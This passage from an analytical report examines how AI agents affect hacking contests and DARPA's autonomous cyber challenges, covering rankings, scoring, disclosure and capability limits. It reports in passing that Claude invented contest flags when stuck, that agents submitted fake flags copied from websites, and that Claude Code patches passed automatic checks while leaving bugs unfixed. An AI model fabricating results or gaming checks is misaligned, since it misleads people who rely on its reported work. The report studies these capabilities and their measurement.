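The open field at BSidesSF changed quickly. The contest has easy to medium challenges and a $1,500 prize for the winner. In 2025 only one team came close to solving every challenge. In 2026, 16 teams solved them all, and each challenge was solved by at least 25 teams.

Include Security's player finished 5th in 2025, playing alone, and estimates that the same performance without AI would have come 75th in 2026. The player therefore installed hacking tools on a virtual machine, opened a separate copy of Claude Code for each challenge, running Claude Opus 4.6 on a $100-a-month subscription, and gave each copy a single sentence of instructions. By moving between the windows and occasionally steering the agents, the player solved almost every challenge but finished well outside the top ten.

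According to the same account, the top ten teams had automated the whole process. Their software watched the contest site for new challenges, started several agents on each one and submitted any flag they found. The winners ran different models side by side, with a small one for quick solves and a slower one for difficult challenges. Another model passed discoveries between the agents and prompted any that got stuck. Many teams had the same score, so speed decided the order, which depended on money for more agents and faster machines.

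Carnegie Mellon University's picoCTF, a contest for students, changed in the same way. In 2026 the top 50 teams all solved every challenge, according to CyLab Academy, which runs the contest. From 2021 to 2025, teams ranked 6th to 50th had solved between 71% and 92% of the hard challenges. The median time to the first solve of a hard challenge fell to five minutes, from between 40 and 340 minutes in earlier years.

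CyLab can't see which tools people use on their own computers, so it can only infer that they used AI. Its staff considered whether easier challenges, leaked flags or stronger players could explain the rush of solves in 2026. Leaks usually produce a late cluster of solves among weaker teams, but this rush began as soon as the contest opened. The staff judged the difficulty to be stable, though they were assessing their own challenges. More direct evidence came from entrants who complained about being disqualified because their agents had copied fake flags from websites that claimed to have the answers, then submitted them without anyone checking.

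In its 2026 benchmark, Hack The Box counted agents by the accounts that teams registered for them. It found 93 agent accounts on 54 teams, 46 of them active. Teams with agent accounts took 17 of the top 25 places and 16 of the next 75. The accounts submitted only 4.2% of the flags, which probably underestimates AI's share, since a person can submit a flag that an agent found. A team without an agent account may also have used AI in a chat window.

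Most of the speed-up in that contest happened before the agents of 2026 existed. The median solve came 26.1 hours after the start in 2024, 16.3 hours in 2025 and 13.8 hours in 2026. Hack The Box lists better preparation, reusable tools and familiarity with the platform as likely causes besides agents, and says that finding agents on strong teams does not show that the agents made those teams strong.

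### What a rank compares in a mixed field

Suppose a contest has 100 human teams and 20 challenges, and an AI agent can solve 17 of the challenges unattended. Ten teams solve more than 17 without AI, so the agent places 11th. A year later, all 100 teams run the same agent, and half of them also solve one more challenge by hand. The agent on its own can now place no higher than 51st, although neither the model nor anyone's skill has changed. If the agent improves until it solves all 20, it ties with every team that runs it, and speed decides its place.

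A high rank in such a field shows that an entry beat other entries using AI, perhaps because it had a better harness, a bigger budget or more capable people. The rank can't show skill above that of most competent people, as Premise 1 requires, because the other entrants' scores include AI solves. Premise 3 doesn't solve this problem, because even an entry that ran with no human help would have competed against other agents.

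The other measures of human difficulty have also become less reliable. The least-solved challenge at BSidesSF had 25 solvers, a count that no longer indicates how hard it was for people. Solving times from picoCTF in 2026 would make hard challenges look like five-minute tasks, and a time horizon calculated from them would be far too short.

### How organisers responded

LakeCTF, a contest that belongs to EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, banned AI. Its 2026 final brought ten teams and 80 people to the campus for eight hours and roughly 20 challenges. Luca Di Bartolomeo, one of its founders, told EPFL (2026) that most major contests had banned AI only partially, only regional ones had tried full bans, and LakeCTF was the first major open contest to adopt one. He was surprised by how much the players liked the ban. One competitor complained that contests had mostly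 become about who has the better AI over the previous few months. Another organiser, Deirdre Rochat, argued that people lose much of their motivation to write challenges when a machine will be solving them.

A ban is easier to enforce with 80 people in one building, though EPFL does not describe how the organisers did it. CyLab Academy doubts that detecting or forbidding AI can work in a large online contest, where organisers cannot verify who or what is solving the challenges. It expects fair comparisons between people to move to classrooms, clubs and local events, where competitors can watch each other work. It is also developing badges for progress through its courses.

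LakeCTF's ban also preserves a human baseline for measuring AI. Researchers could run agents on the final's challenges before any write-ups appear and compare the results with those of ten strong teams that worked without AI help. They would have to leave out a few challenges, such as an arcade fighting game and one that involved fishing a plastic duck out of a paddling pool with string. The human sample would be small, but it would be a known group of experts, which an open scoreboard no longer provides.

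Other organisers separated human and AI teams or redesigned their contests. Hack The Box kept the two apart at NeuroGrid, though its report describes no check that the human-only teams worked without AI. UCSB added challenges about AI agents to its student contest, and the 2026 DEF CON qualifier included live solving. DARPA avoided the problem by forbidding human help in its contests.

### What an entry would have to disclose

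An outsider can credit an AI system with a score only by checking what the people did and what the attempt cost. This takes more than a statement that the entry was autonomous. Most of these contests never asked for the evidence:

| Disclosure | What it would establish | Who required it |
|---|---|---|
| Complete records of the agent's actions and their results | That the flag followed from the work | CSAW |
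| Every message a person sent after the start | Whether anyone steered | CSAW, which also rejected solves with hints |
| Harness code and model versions | Whether others could repeat the result, and which model it describes | CSAW, for the code |
| Attempts, tokens, machines and running time | Whether the score came from a bigger budget | None; HalCTF gave every agent the same model service |

CSAW's requirement worked partly because there were few entries. Xi and colleagues had 22 valid submissions to read in the standard track, and reviewing thousands of teams that way would be impractical. Organisers of large contests could require logs only from entries that want an official AI ranking, or only from prizewinners.

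Logs also depend on teams being honest. Xi and colleagues caught the team that had given its agent a hint because the hint was still in the log, but a team could rewrite its agent's instructions between two runs and submit only the second run's log. An organiser could prevent this by running the agents on its own machines, or by routing every model call through a server that keeps a copy and records spending.

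Entrants rarely publish their spending voluntarily. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues fault Anthropic for omitting such figures, but they don't report how many tokens CAI used to win NeuroGrid or what those tokens cost.

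## The hardest contests and what AI teams could not solve

By spring 2026, agents were solving nearly everything in easy and medium contests, so better evidence of what AI could not do comes from contests that experienced players find hard, such as PlaidCTF, hxp, Codegate and especially DEF CON. That evidence is more limited, because few entries ran without human help and most accounts of what the AI did come from players.

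### What makes an elite challenge hard

Jukebooox, a challenge from the DEF CON final of August 2025, combined several kinds of difficulty. A member of the finalist team Friendly Maltese Citizens describes it in SRLabs' *Competing at the DEF CON CTF Finals 2025* (2025). Players uploaded songs to a virtual jukebox and tried to make one that attacked the devices listening to it. In the second of three stages, a simulated laptop recorded the song onto a simulated hard disk. The laptop program had a memory flaw that appeared only after 16 failed attempts to write to the disk. Certain sounds can stop a real hard disk from writing by setting off its shock sensors, and players had to make a song that did the same to the simulated one. They then needed several more steps to turn the flaw into control of the program.

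The team spotted the flaw quickly but could not trigger it until they reused a sound file they had captured from another team. They learned about the shock sensors only after the contest.

Long chains of steps are hard partly because each step adds a chance of failure. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time and can't correct its mistakes finishes a ten-step chain 35% of the time. At 80%, it finishes 11% of the time. In practice agents can correct mistakes, as the one in the XOR example did when it read an error message and fixed its program. Agents got less feedback in Jukebooox, where a song that caused fifteen failed writes looked the same from the outside as one that caused none.

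Agents also do worse on topics that little has been written about. When Include Security asked players from Organizers, a semi-retired top team, which challenges still resisted AI, they named those that depend on the internals of poorly documented software, and said that documentation that contradicts the source code works even better. Challenges that involve attacking symmetric ciphers, which use the same key to encrypt and decrypt, have stayed hard for AI longer than other cryptography challenges because players have published fewer write-ups about them. "Guessy" challenges, where the solver has to guess the author's idea from few clues, are also hard for AI, but people don't enjoy them.

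Organisers can invent new material for a contest, so that no model has been trained on write-ups about it. The 2026 DEF CON final included a custom computer architecture and a programming language made of bird emoji, according to Georgia Tech, which had nine members on the winning team.

### How a few hard challenges decide the ranking

Under dynamic scoring, the challenges that AI can solve lose most of their value because so many teams solve them. At BSidesSF, the hardest challenges were worth up to ten times as much as the easiest.

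Under the invented scoring rule from earlier, a challenge is worth 500 points if only one team solves it and never less than 100. Suppose a contest has 30 challenges, and 60 teams run agents that solve the same 24. Each of those 24 is worth the minimum of 100 points, so all 60 teams get 2,400 points from them. The other six need human experts. A team that is alone in solving three of the six gets 1,500 points for them. Even if that team used no AI and solved only 18 of the easier challenges by hand, it would finish with 3,300 points, 900 ahead of every team that relied entirely on its agents.

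The teams that relied on their agents solved 80% of the challenges. A team can therefore rank low at an elite contest despite a high solve rate, while a team in the "top 5%" of an open field can have a low one.

UMDCTF, a student-run contest at the University of Maryland, came down to a single challenge in April 2026. ZDNet Korea's *"국내 해커 53명 구성 '독도'팀 결성 세계 대회 2위"* (2026), an interview with the leader of the Korean team D0kdo, reports that the team had 53 members, most of them security professionals, and led almost throughout. Near the end, another team solved a binary exploitation challenge that no team had solved before, and took first place in the general division. All of D0kdo's members then worked on the remaining unsolved challenges, but these were of an unfamiliar kind and nobody solved one. The leader doesn't mention AI, but the scoring would have given a single hard challenge the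 same weight if every team had used it.

Debono describes the change as a shift in the curve of results against skill. Before AI, results rose steadily from a low base. With AI, weak players start high, the curve is almost flat through the middle, and it rises sharply only for the very best players. If he is right, rank in a hard contest still reflects human skill near the top but reflects very little of it in the middle.

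### From no solves to a whole category, April to December 2025

In April 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Anthropic's newest public model, Claude solved nothing at PlaidCTF or the DEF CON qualifier. DEF CON's *Claude--Climbing a CTF Scoreboard Near You* (2025), the summary of a conference talk about these entries, puts Claude in the top 3% at PicoCTF and adds that it made up flags at PlaidCTF when it was stuck. Failures in a single harness are weak evidence of a limit on Claude's ability, but they do show that a top 3% finish in a contest aimed at high-school students did not predict success on expert-level challenges.

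Four months later, an agent won matches in LiveCTF, a side tournament at the DEF CON final in which one player from each of two teams races to solve the same challenge on a live stream. Blue Water won the tournament, and SRLabs reports that the team's agent independently solved three of the challenges in the five matches. The agent appears to have been based on Devin, a commercial AI software engineer, with about ten copies running in parallel. In one match the player kept working after the agent had submitted the correct flag, so he was almost certainly not steering it. Few contests provide evidence this good for premise 3.

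According to Include Security, AI did much to solve only two challenges at the 2025 final. The two counts conflict, but by either one, AI contributed to only a small part of the final. LiveCTF's designers also aim for challenges that top players can solve in under an hour, while Jukebooox took days, including the wait between its stages.

Include Security reported that AI could "apparently" solve the cryptography challenges at hxp, one of the hardest online contests, without human help in December 2025. The claim is second-hand, and Include Security doesn't name the model. If this is true, AI had reached the level of an elite contest in one category but still couldn't solve most challenges at hxp and DEF CON. The three events had different challenges, models and harnesses, so their results can't be used to measure the rate of progress.

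### Hard contests in the first half of 2026

By early 2026, players thought that AI had become necessary in some strong contests. sylvie.fyi's *ritsec 2026* (2026), written by the challenge design lead for a student-run contest, describes the prevailing view among players that nobody could place well in that year's qualifier run by the team DiceGang without letting AI solve at least some of the challenges. This is an opinion, though the writer found it nearly unanimous among friends.

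Some organisers tried to write challenges that agents could not solve. At the April 2026 final of TISC, a Singaporean contest, 50 players had six hours to solve five challenges in one room. *TISC @ DEF CON Singapore 2026 finals* (2026), a finalist's account, says that the organisers worked hard to keep the challenges from being easy for Claude Opus or Mythos, a stronger model that Anthropic had given only to selected partners. Meeting in person gave the organisers options that an online contest doesn't have. Include Security says that challenge authors now have to guess what the next model will be able to do.

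South Korea's Codegate let an AI entrant into its final for the first time in July 2026. 유 (2026), in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*, reports that the AI came 18th in the general division, and that observers took this to mean AI could not yet match human strategy and judgment on complex problems. One entry in one two-day final is weak evidence for that. The other finalists had qualified, so the AI was ranked against strong teams, some of which may have used AI themselves. If Codegate used dynamic scoring, as most contests do, the AI could also have solved a large share of the challenges and still placed 18th.

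### DEF CON CTF 2026

In 2026 a new group, the Benevolent Bureau of Birds, took over DEF CON's contest after winning a four-year term through competitive bidding. The University of British Columbia describes the group as more than 30 students and alumni from UBC and Carnegie Mellon University (UBC, 2026). The same alliance had won the final in each of the previous four years as Maple Mallard Magistrates, so the reigning champions wrote the challenges.

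The qualifier ran online from 22 to 24 May, and 686 teams competed for 12 places in the final. According to 이, a reporter for the Korean news agency Newspim, its rules were the first at DEF CON to deal with AI. They restricted solving by AI alone and put teams that did it at a disadvantage in the scoring. CloudLabs, a student group on the Brazilian team that came 28th, says AI could help as long as people led the work, and its team declared its policy as "HumanLedAi". With so many teams working on their own computers, the organisers presumably had to rely on such declarations, so the qualifier can't show how far AI alone would have got.

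For the final, from 7 to 9 August in Las Vegas, the organisers dropped the restrictions. 서울신문, a Seoul newspaper, describes a mixture of attack-and-defence and king of the hill. The teams played for about seven hours on each of the first two days and two and a half on the third, and could keep working through the nights. Blue Water won. CTFtime has the 2025 scores, and Georgia Tech reports those for 2026:

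| Place | 2025 final | Points | 2026 final | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maple Mallard Magistrates | 976,068 | Blue Water | 578,103 |
| 2 | Blue Water | 837,676 | 0x4b52 | 454,797 |
| 3 | SuperDiceCode | 541,693 | SuperDiceCodeLovers | 425,686 |

The table suggests a simpler explanation than AI for Blue Water's 2026 win, although the team's agent had drawn attention in 2025. Blue Water had come second three years in a row, and the team that beat it in 2025 was running the contest in 2026. Blue Water is also a merger of six teams. Since all 12 finalists could use AI, their ranking can't show how much it contributed.

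Accounts of the win differ in how much weight they give AI. Georgia Tech's report doesn't mention it. The report credits the doctoral student Kevin Stevens with building a service for a new rule, under which a team recovered part of the points for a stolen flag if it found that flag in recorded network traffic. A subheading in a Korean journalist's article, 김 (2026), in *[기자수첩] 해킹 올림픽 '데프콘 2026'이 보여준 것*, says that a team's competitive edge is how well it handles AI.

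Park Se-jun has won the DEF CON final a record nine times. Three days before the qualifier, he announced his retirement in an interview, 주간경향's *전문 지식 없이도 해킹 가능…누구나 해커가 될 수 있다는 게 위험*, and said that the contest was no longer fun. He thought it had turned from a test of creativity into a race to solve challenges quickly with AI, and that people now did less of the attacking and patching themselves. Park's company, Theori, sells an automated system for finding software flaws, so he has a reason to talk up AI, but he also gave up something he was exceptionally good at.

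Some groups now both build agents and play in elite finals. EQST, the hacking group of the Korean security company SK Shieldus, came fifth among about 200 teams in AI Village's agents-only contest at DEF CON and also had members on a joint team in the human final.

Organisers have responded to this change in different ways. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* bans even AI autocomplete. DEF CON's organisers limited AI in the qualifier, where hundreds of teams competed remotely, but allowed it in the final, where 12 teams faced each other. Jamie Polintan, who helped lead their bid, had told UBC in March that they wanted to emphasise community and enjoyment. A qualifier full of unattended agents would have worked against that.

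### Two challenges from the 2026 qualifier

CloudLabs published write-ups of two challenges on which its team used agents. The agents made no progress on night-owl, but one supplied a missing part of the solution to rfc1149a.

Night-owl came with a 20-second radio recording from a fictional classroom system that students use to answer quizzes. The team worked out how the signal jumped between frequencies and isolated 68 short bursts, each a steady tone. It looked for student numbers and answers in the bursts, since such a system has to record who gave which answer. An agent found that the tones fitted a grid of 32 steps, which suggested a code with five bits per tone, but the fit was a coincidence. When the team ran out of ideas, it left the search to agents, which tried many groupings, alphabets and ciphers without producing readable text.

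After the contest, a solver from another team published the answer. The pitch of each tone stood directly for one character, and most of the characters were junk. Keeping only lowercase letters and underscores left 24 characters that spelled out the flag. The signal contained no student numbers or answers. CloudLabs considers night-owl a poor challenge because its story misled people who took it seriously, and it is close to the "guessy" kind that the Organizers players described.

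The second challenge, rfc1149a, was a joke about sending internet traffic by carrier pigeon. The organisers supplied photographs of paper strips covered in numbers that represented pieces of network traffic. Many people typed the numbers in by hand overnight. The traffic included an administrator's eight-character login code, but the strip that should have shown it was missing.

Henrique Marcomini, a member of the team, noticed that the traffic also contained a checksum, a short number computed from the whole message so that the receiver can detect errors. The missing characters were part of that calculation, so the checksum could rule out nearly all of the 4.3 billion possible codes, but only if the team knew every other character in the message, including a timestamp that was also missing. The team's first two guesses at the timestamp failed. Another member then asked an agent to work out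 the time from clues in the surrounding traffic, and its answer, 22:20:21, was right. That left about 35,000 possible codes, few enough to test, and one of them gave the team the flag.

The solution to rfc1149a was a long chain that occupied many people for a night, while night-owl needed one short idea once the team had cleaned up the signal, so length doesn't explain the difference. In rfc1149a, a person had already found the method, and the agent got a narrow question whose answer the team could check. In night-owl, the agents inherited the team's mistaken assumption about what the signal contained, and they couldn't tell from their failed decodings that it was wrong. An agent that had started without that assumption might have found the mapping sooner, though that is speculation. Both results come from one team that used agents as assistants, so neither shows what an unattended agent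 would have done.

### Do attack-and-defence contests remain a human strength?

The claim is plausible because live opponents keep changing the problem. The 2025 DEF CON final offers some support. All the solves that SRLabs credits to Blue Water's agent came in LiveCTF, where the challenges are short, separate and of the usual jeopardy types. Include Security remarked that AI was of little use elsewhere, which covers the attack-and-defence services. However, those services were also much harder than the LiveCTF challenges. One was a large program that contained more than ten challenges. Because the format and the difficulty changed together, it is unclear from this event which of them stopped the AI.

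Several parts of attack-and-defence look well suited to machines. In the first stage of Jukebooox, SRLabs' author and his teammates did not know enough about audio to write their own attack, so they captured flags by replaying one that another team had used on them. Scripts ran the team's attacks against every opponent in each round and submitted the flags. Patches are also public at DEF CON, so a team can defend itself by copying a rival's. An agent that reads traffic continuously could do much of this work.

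But opponents anticipate copying. Some teams disguise their traffic, and some hide a back door in their own patch to break into any team that copies it. An agent that installed such a patch without examining it would be worse off. According to SRLabs, its author's team, which finished eighth of 12, had no specialised tools for these tricks, so many people share this weakness.

The best test against live opponents covers only defence. In April 2026 Anthropic entered a team made up only of Claude agents in the national final of the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, alongside the ten best college teams in the United States. About 30 professional hackers attacked the teams, according to *Swarnam at NCCDC Nationals* (2026), an account by one of the attackers. The New York Times' *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) reports that the Claude team used up to 32 agents,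 had little help from Anthropic's staff and finished seventh of 11. Each student team had eight people. The two hackers assigned to attack the Claude team also used AI agents, but watched them closely and gave them narrow tasks.

The agents finished seventh, defending better than four of the ten best student teams in the country and worse than six. The students were not professionals, and the agents never had to attack anyone. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that AI fails when it faces an active opponent.

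No comparable result exists for the full format at the top level. Mayhem, the program that won DARPA's contest in 2016, played in that year's DEF CON final, and no autonomous system seems to have played in one since. The 2026 rules made this unlikely, because teams had to get through a qualifier that penalised solving by AI alone. The absence of AI teams from the final therefore reflects the entry conditions more than what agents can do. Letting an unattended agent compete in the final as a thirteenth entrant, with a log of everything it did, would produce better evidence in one weekend than the whole record so far.

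## DARPA's contests between autonomous systems

Mayhem earned its place in the 2016 DEF CON final by winning DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge. DARPA held the challenge's final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. The seven finalists were cyber reasoning systems, programs that find, prove and patch software flaws without human help. DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge of 2023 to 2025, added language models and real software.

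### The Cyber Grand Challenge and Mayhem

For the contest, DARPA (2016) hid bugs in custom software that nobody had analysed before. The machines received compiled programs without source code, and an air gap cut them off from outside help.

Brumley (2018), head of ForAllSecure, the company that built the winning system, Mayhem, explains the game in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*. Each machine sent DARPA attacks and repaired versions of the programs. An attack scored if it worked against the opponents' copies. A repaired program scored if it resisted attack, kept all its functions and ran about as fast as before. DARPA then gave each repaired program to the opponents, who could copy the repair or look for a way around it. The contest ran for 96 rounds in just over nine hours, according to Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, so a round averaged less than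 six minutes. If a patch slowed a program by 5%, Mayhem might do better to leave the flaw in place, unless an opponent appeared to be attacking it.

Mayhem found 67% of its bugs by fuzzing, which means feeding a program mutated inputs until it crashes. It found the other 33% by symbolic execution, which treats the input as an unknown and solves for the values that would send the program down each branch. Suppose a program crashes only when the square of a number equals 1,522,756. Random guesses will almost never trigger the crash, but an equation solver gets 1,234 at once. Brumley says the split understates symbolic execution's contribution, because it often reached a promising part of a program where the fuzzer then found the bug.

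Mayhem won $2 million and an invitation to play the human teams at DEF CON that week. Mike Walker, who managed the Grand Challenge for DARPA, said that any finish except last place would be shocking. Mayhem finished last of 15 teams. LegitBS (2016), which ran DEF CON's contest at the time, reported 72,047 points for Mayhem, 73,368 for the team in 14th and 113,555 for the winner, Carnegie Mellon's PPP.

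Mayhem finished last, behind all 14 human teams, but a percentile would hide that its score was within 2% of that of a team good enough to reach the DEF CON final. LegitBS adds that Mayhem pulled ahead of human teams many times during the game. Its score may overstate how well it played, though, if teams got a large share of their points just for keeping their software running. The format also helped it. LegitBS's *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* explains that, because a machine was playing, all the challenges would be programs of the Grand Challenge type instead of the usual wide mixture.

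### How the AI Cyber Challenge worked

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health research. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper on its system, contrasts the contrived computer architecture of DARPA's 2016 contest with the real open-source software used in the new one, the kind hospitals and energy companies depend on.

The most complete account is by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, who studied the code of all seven finalists and the organisers' database of logs and scores. They are not neutral, since they include members of the winning team, Team Atlanta, and of two other finalist teams, as well as staff of Kudu Dynamics, which ran the contest. A gift from Team Atlanta also paid for part of the work. However, they let all seven teams review drafts, and three confirmed the descriptions of their systems.

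Forty-two teams entered the semifinal in August 2024, and seven reached the final a year later. After three unscored practice rounds, the finalists' systems ran for about 143 hours with no human help and no internet access except to approved language models. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on model credits.

The organisers took 24 projects written in C or Java, including the file-transfer tool curl and Wireshark, which records network traffic. They planted 63 flaws, most of them modelled on past bugs but new, so that models could not have memorised them. The projects ranged from 16,000 to 4.9 million lines of code. Every scored project came with test drivers, the small programs fuzzers need to pass inputs to the code under test.

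A challenge began when the organisers sent a system either a whole codebase, with 12 hours to work on it, or a set of recent changes to one, with six hours. The system had to build the software, search it for flaws and submit any of four things:

| Submission | What it is | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | An input that makes the software crash or otherwise misbehave | 1 to 2 |
| Patch | A repair that removes the flaw and keeps the software working | 3 to 6 |
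| Report check | A verdict on whether an automatic code checker's warning is true | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle | A statement that certain proofs, patches and reports concern the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

The organisers tested each patch against every team's proofs, so a repair that stopped only the system's own crashing input could fail. They also sent the systems 13 warnings to check, five of which were false.

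The points reflect how much of a developer's time each submission would save. A proof, patch or report check earned full points if it came at once and half if it came at the deadline. An accuracy multiplier then reduced a system's total for the challenge if many of its submissions were wrong. Zhang and colleagues write that 90% accuracy cost almost nothing, 50% cost 6% and 40% cost 13%. These examples fit the formula

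multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴,

where r is the share of submissions that were correct.

Suppose a system finds one flaw in a six-hour challenge. It submits a proof after an hour and a half, a correct patch after three hours, and a correct verdict on a related warning halfway through the time allowed for it. If a submission's value falls linearly from full to half over the time allowed, the proof earns 2 × 0.875 = 1.75 points, the patch 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 and the verdict 1 × 0.75 = 0.75, for a total of 7. A correct bundle linking all three adds another 7. If the system also submitted four wrong patches, only half of its eight submissions would be correct, and a multiplier of 1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.9375 would reduce the 14 points to about 13.1.

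A system therefore lost less than one point for four wrong patches, which left room for guessing. It could lose 7 points for a wrong bundle, such as one that paired a patch with the wrong flaw, and that would cancel everything else it had earned on that flaw.

### Atlantis, Buttercup and RoboDuck

Team Atlanta, from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, built Atlantis on the principle that any technique was worth including if it found something the others missed. Several independent bug finders ran in parallel and exchanged promising inputs. Eight patching agents with different designs worked on repairs until one produced a patch that passed the system's checks.

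Trail of Bits, a New York security firm, took a more economical approach with Buttercup. Its engineers divided the work into fixed steps, used conventional tools wherever those were good enough, and called a language model only for the rest. One agent diagnosed the cause of a crash, another chose a repair strategy, a third wrote the repair, and a fourth analysed failures. The firm avoided the most expensive reasoning models because it thought mid-priced ones could handle such well-defined tasks.

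RoboDuck, the system from retired DEF CON champion Park Se-jun's company Theori, gave its models the most freedom. Its agents listed and ranked suspected flaws in the code, then tried to write an input that would trigger each one. RoboDuck could also submit a patch for a flaw it couldn't trigger, though it waited at least 45 minutes before taking that risk.

| | Atlantis | Buttercup | RoboDuck |
|---|---|---|---|
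| Final score | 392.8 | 219.4 | 210.7 |
| Points from proofs | 79.6 | 52.4 | 54.3 |
| Points from patches | 171.0 | 100.9 | 101.6 |
| Points from bundles | 136.2 | 65.1 | 49.8 |
| Correct patches | 31 of 37 | 19 of 24 | 20 of 63 |
| Points lost to the accuracy multiplier | 0.4 | 0.6 | 16.3 |
| Spending on computing and models | $103,300 | $39,600 | $31,800 |

Theori's RoboDuck was ahead of Buttercup before the accuracy penalty. Without the penalty, Theori would have finished second and won $3 million instead of $1.5 million. Most of RoboDuck's wrong submissions came in bursts on a few challenges, so the accuracy figure may understate how good the design was.

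### What decided the ranking

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to whether a system kept running. Atlantis scored in all seven phases of the final. Buttercup and RoboDuck were competitive early on but stopped gaining ground after the third and fourth phases. Wireshark probably caused this by filling their disks, since its 47 test drivers took up about 20.9 gigabytes each, or nearly a terabyte in total. Lacrosse, which came last, produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw before the machine that scheduled its work ran out of memory.

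Even the winner, Atlantis, had failures of this kind. It produced nothing on the challenges based on Apache POI, a Java project. These explanations are partly guesses, because the teams sent the organisers only selected logs. Mayhem won in 2016 despite a similar problem. According to TechBeacon, it crashed and did nothing for most of the last part of the contest.

Systems that spent more on language models placed higher, except that third and fourth place were reversed. A system that crashes also stops spending, so this doesn't show that more model calls bring more points.

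The fifth- and sixth-placed systems suggest that total score is a poor measure of technique. Shellphish, whose earlier system came third in the Grand Challenge, submitted 11 patches, all correct, but scored lower because of configuration errors. BugBuster, from the team 42-b3yond-6ug, earned 70.1 points from proofs, more than any system except Atlantis. It relied on fuzzing, used language models only in supporting roles, and spent about $1,100 on them, compared with $29,400 for Atlantis. It lost most of its patch points because of a bug in how it submitted patches.

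### Plain baselines on the same flaws

After the contest, Zhang and colleagues ran much simpler tools on the 63 flaws to see how hard they were. To find the flaws, they used parallel fuzzing without a language model, running on 16 processor cores per test driver for up to six hours. To patch them, they used Claude Code and MultiRetrieval, a minimal patching agent taken from Atlantis. Both agents ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose training data ended before the organisers wrote the challenges. The researchers ran everything three times and counted a flaw as solved if any run solved it.

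Fuzzing found 34 of the 63 flaws. Claude Code correctly patched 33 and MultiRetrieval 31. Between them the two agents patched 36. The counts that Zhang and colleagues give for the overlap with the contest systems lead to this comparison:

| | Finding | Patching |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 63 | 63 |
| Solved by a baseline | 34 | 36 |
| Solved by at least one contest system | 54 | 43 |
| Solved by a contest system but no baseline | 22 | 16 |
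| Solved by a baseline but no contest system | 2 | 9 |

They conclude that a system that applied these plain techniques reliably under contest conditions would have finished in the top three. They built three of the seven finalists themselves, so the finding is awkward for them and therefore easier to believe. But the baselines had an easier job because they ran in a laboratory and did not have to handle dozens of projects at once. The patching agents also received a working proof for every flaw, including those that fuzzing never found.

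The 22 flaws that only the contest systems found are the best evidence for what language models added. Fuzzing found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where input often must be a valid file in a strict format to reach the flawed code. The contest systems found 8 of the remaining C flaws and 14 of the remaining Java flaws. A model can read the source code, work out the format and write a valid file. Zhang and colleagues credit the models for most of this gain because nearly every team had added them, while few had improved the fuzzers in other ways. They did not test this by rerunning a system without the models.

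Fifteen of the 22 flaws were in challenges where the organisers had supplied a set of recent changes, which narrowed the system's search. When flaws were behind several steps of encryption or encoding, the models' mistakes accumulated, and every team missed two such flaws in curl.

Claude Code's patches for 53 flaws passed every automatic check, but reviewers judged 20 of those patches wrong. When a program got stuck in an endless loop, for example, an agent might cap the number of repetitions without fixing the cause. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours along the edges. The best contest systems did better, with 16% to 21% of their patches wrong. They typically tested a patch against several crashing inputs or had a model criticise it before submission.

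### Found, patched and counted

Two different pairs of percentages circulate for the contest's main results. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. An earlier version of the announcement gave the total as 70 planted flaws, which makes the shares 77% and 61%. The competition's administrator later determined that there were 63, so the correct shares are 86% and 68%. The corrected announcement still wrongly describes the 68% as a share of the flaws that the systems identified, which would be 80% (43 of 54).

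All these figures combine the results of seven systems, so a flaw counts as found if any one of them found it. Atlantis, the best of the seven, submitted 43 correct proofs. Some of those may have been for flaws that weren't planted, so it found at most 68% of the 63 planted flaws.

DARPA also reports a rise from the semifinal, where systems found 37% of the flaws and patched 25%. Better models probably contributed, but so did a year of engineering and a new set of challenges. The rules also changed. At the semifinal, a system could earn points for a patch only if it had proved the flaw itself, which handicapped systems that were good at repairing flaws but bad at finding them.

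The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, six in C and 12 in Java, and 11 patches. One project's maintainers had independently found and fixed one of the flaws. Zhang and colleagues count 25 flaws in ten projects, with 12 patched. Neither account explains the difference, though DARPA published its number as the contest ended and Zhang and colleagues worked from the full database. Each of the seven systems found at least one unplanted flaw. These flaws matter more to premise 6 than the planted ones because no organiser had placed them where a system could reach them.

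DARPA's figure of $152 is an average cost per "competition task". DARPA doesn't define a task or say that the figure is the price of a success, though some readers take it that way. Zhang and colleagues report spending that totals about $355,500 for the seven teams. This is about $960 per team for each of the 53 projects, five of which the organisers left out of the scoring. It is also about $3,600 for each of the 99 correct patches, including the cost of finding the flaws and of everything that failed. The cost per patch is more than twenty times DARPA's figure, though it could still be cheap for repairing a flaw in important software.

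### What the final can show about headroom

Petrov and Volkov mention the AI Cyber Challenge in a footnote as the only contest they knew of that resembled their own, though it focused on defence. Its one clear strength as evidence for hidden capability concerns premise 3, that the AI system earned the score. That premise is much better supported here than for any entry in an open contest, because the systems ran for six days on a controlled network with nobody steering them. However, the score reflects the whole system, including the two years of human engineering that went into it.

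No people attempted the 63 flaws given to the autonomous systems, so there is no human solve rate, solving time or rank to compare with theirs. DARPA compares the systems' cost with bug bounties, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars, but those prices are for flaws of very different severity and don't show how long an expert would have needed.

DARPA's 2025 contest also tested different skills from those an attacker needs. To prove a flaw, a system only had to trigger it, for instance by crashing the program, while an attacker usually has to turn the crash into control of the machine. A patch earned three times as many points as a proof, so a team that wanted to win put its effort into repairs. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the same system would attack well, and a poor score doesn't rule it out. The Grand Challenge of 2016 came closer to attack, since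 its machines scored by exploiting each other's software.

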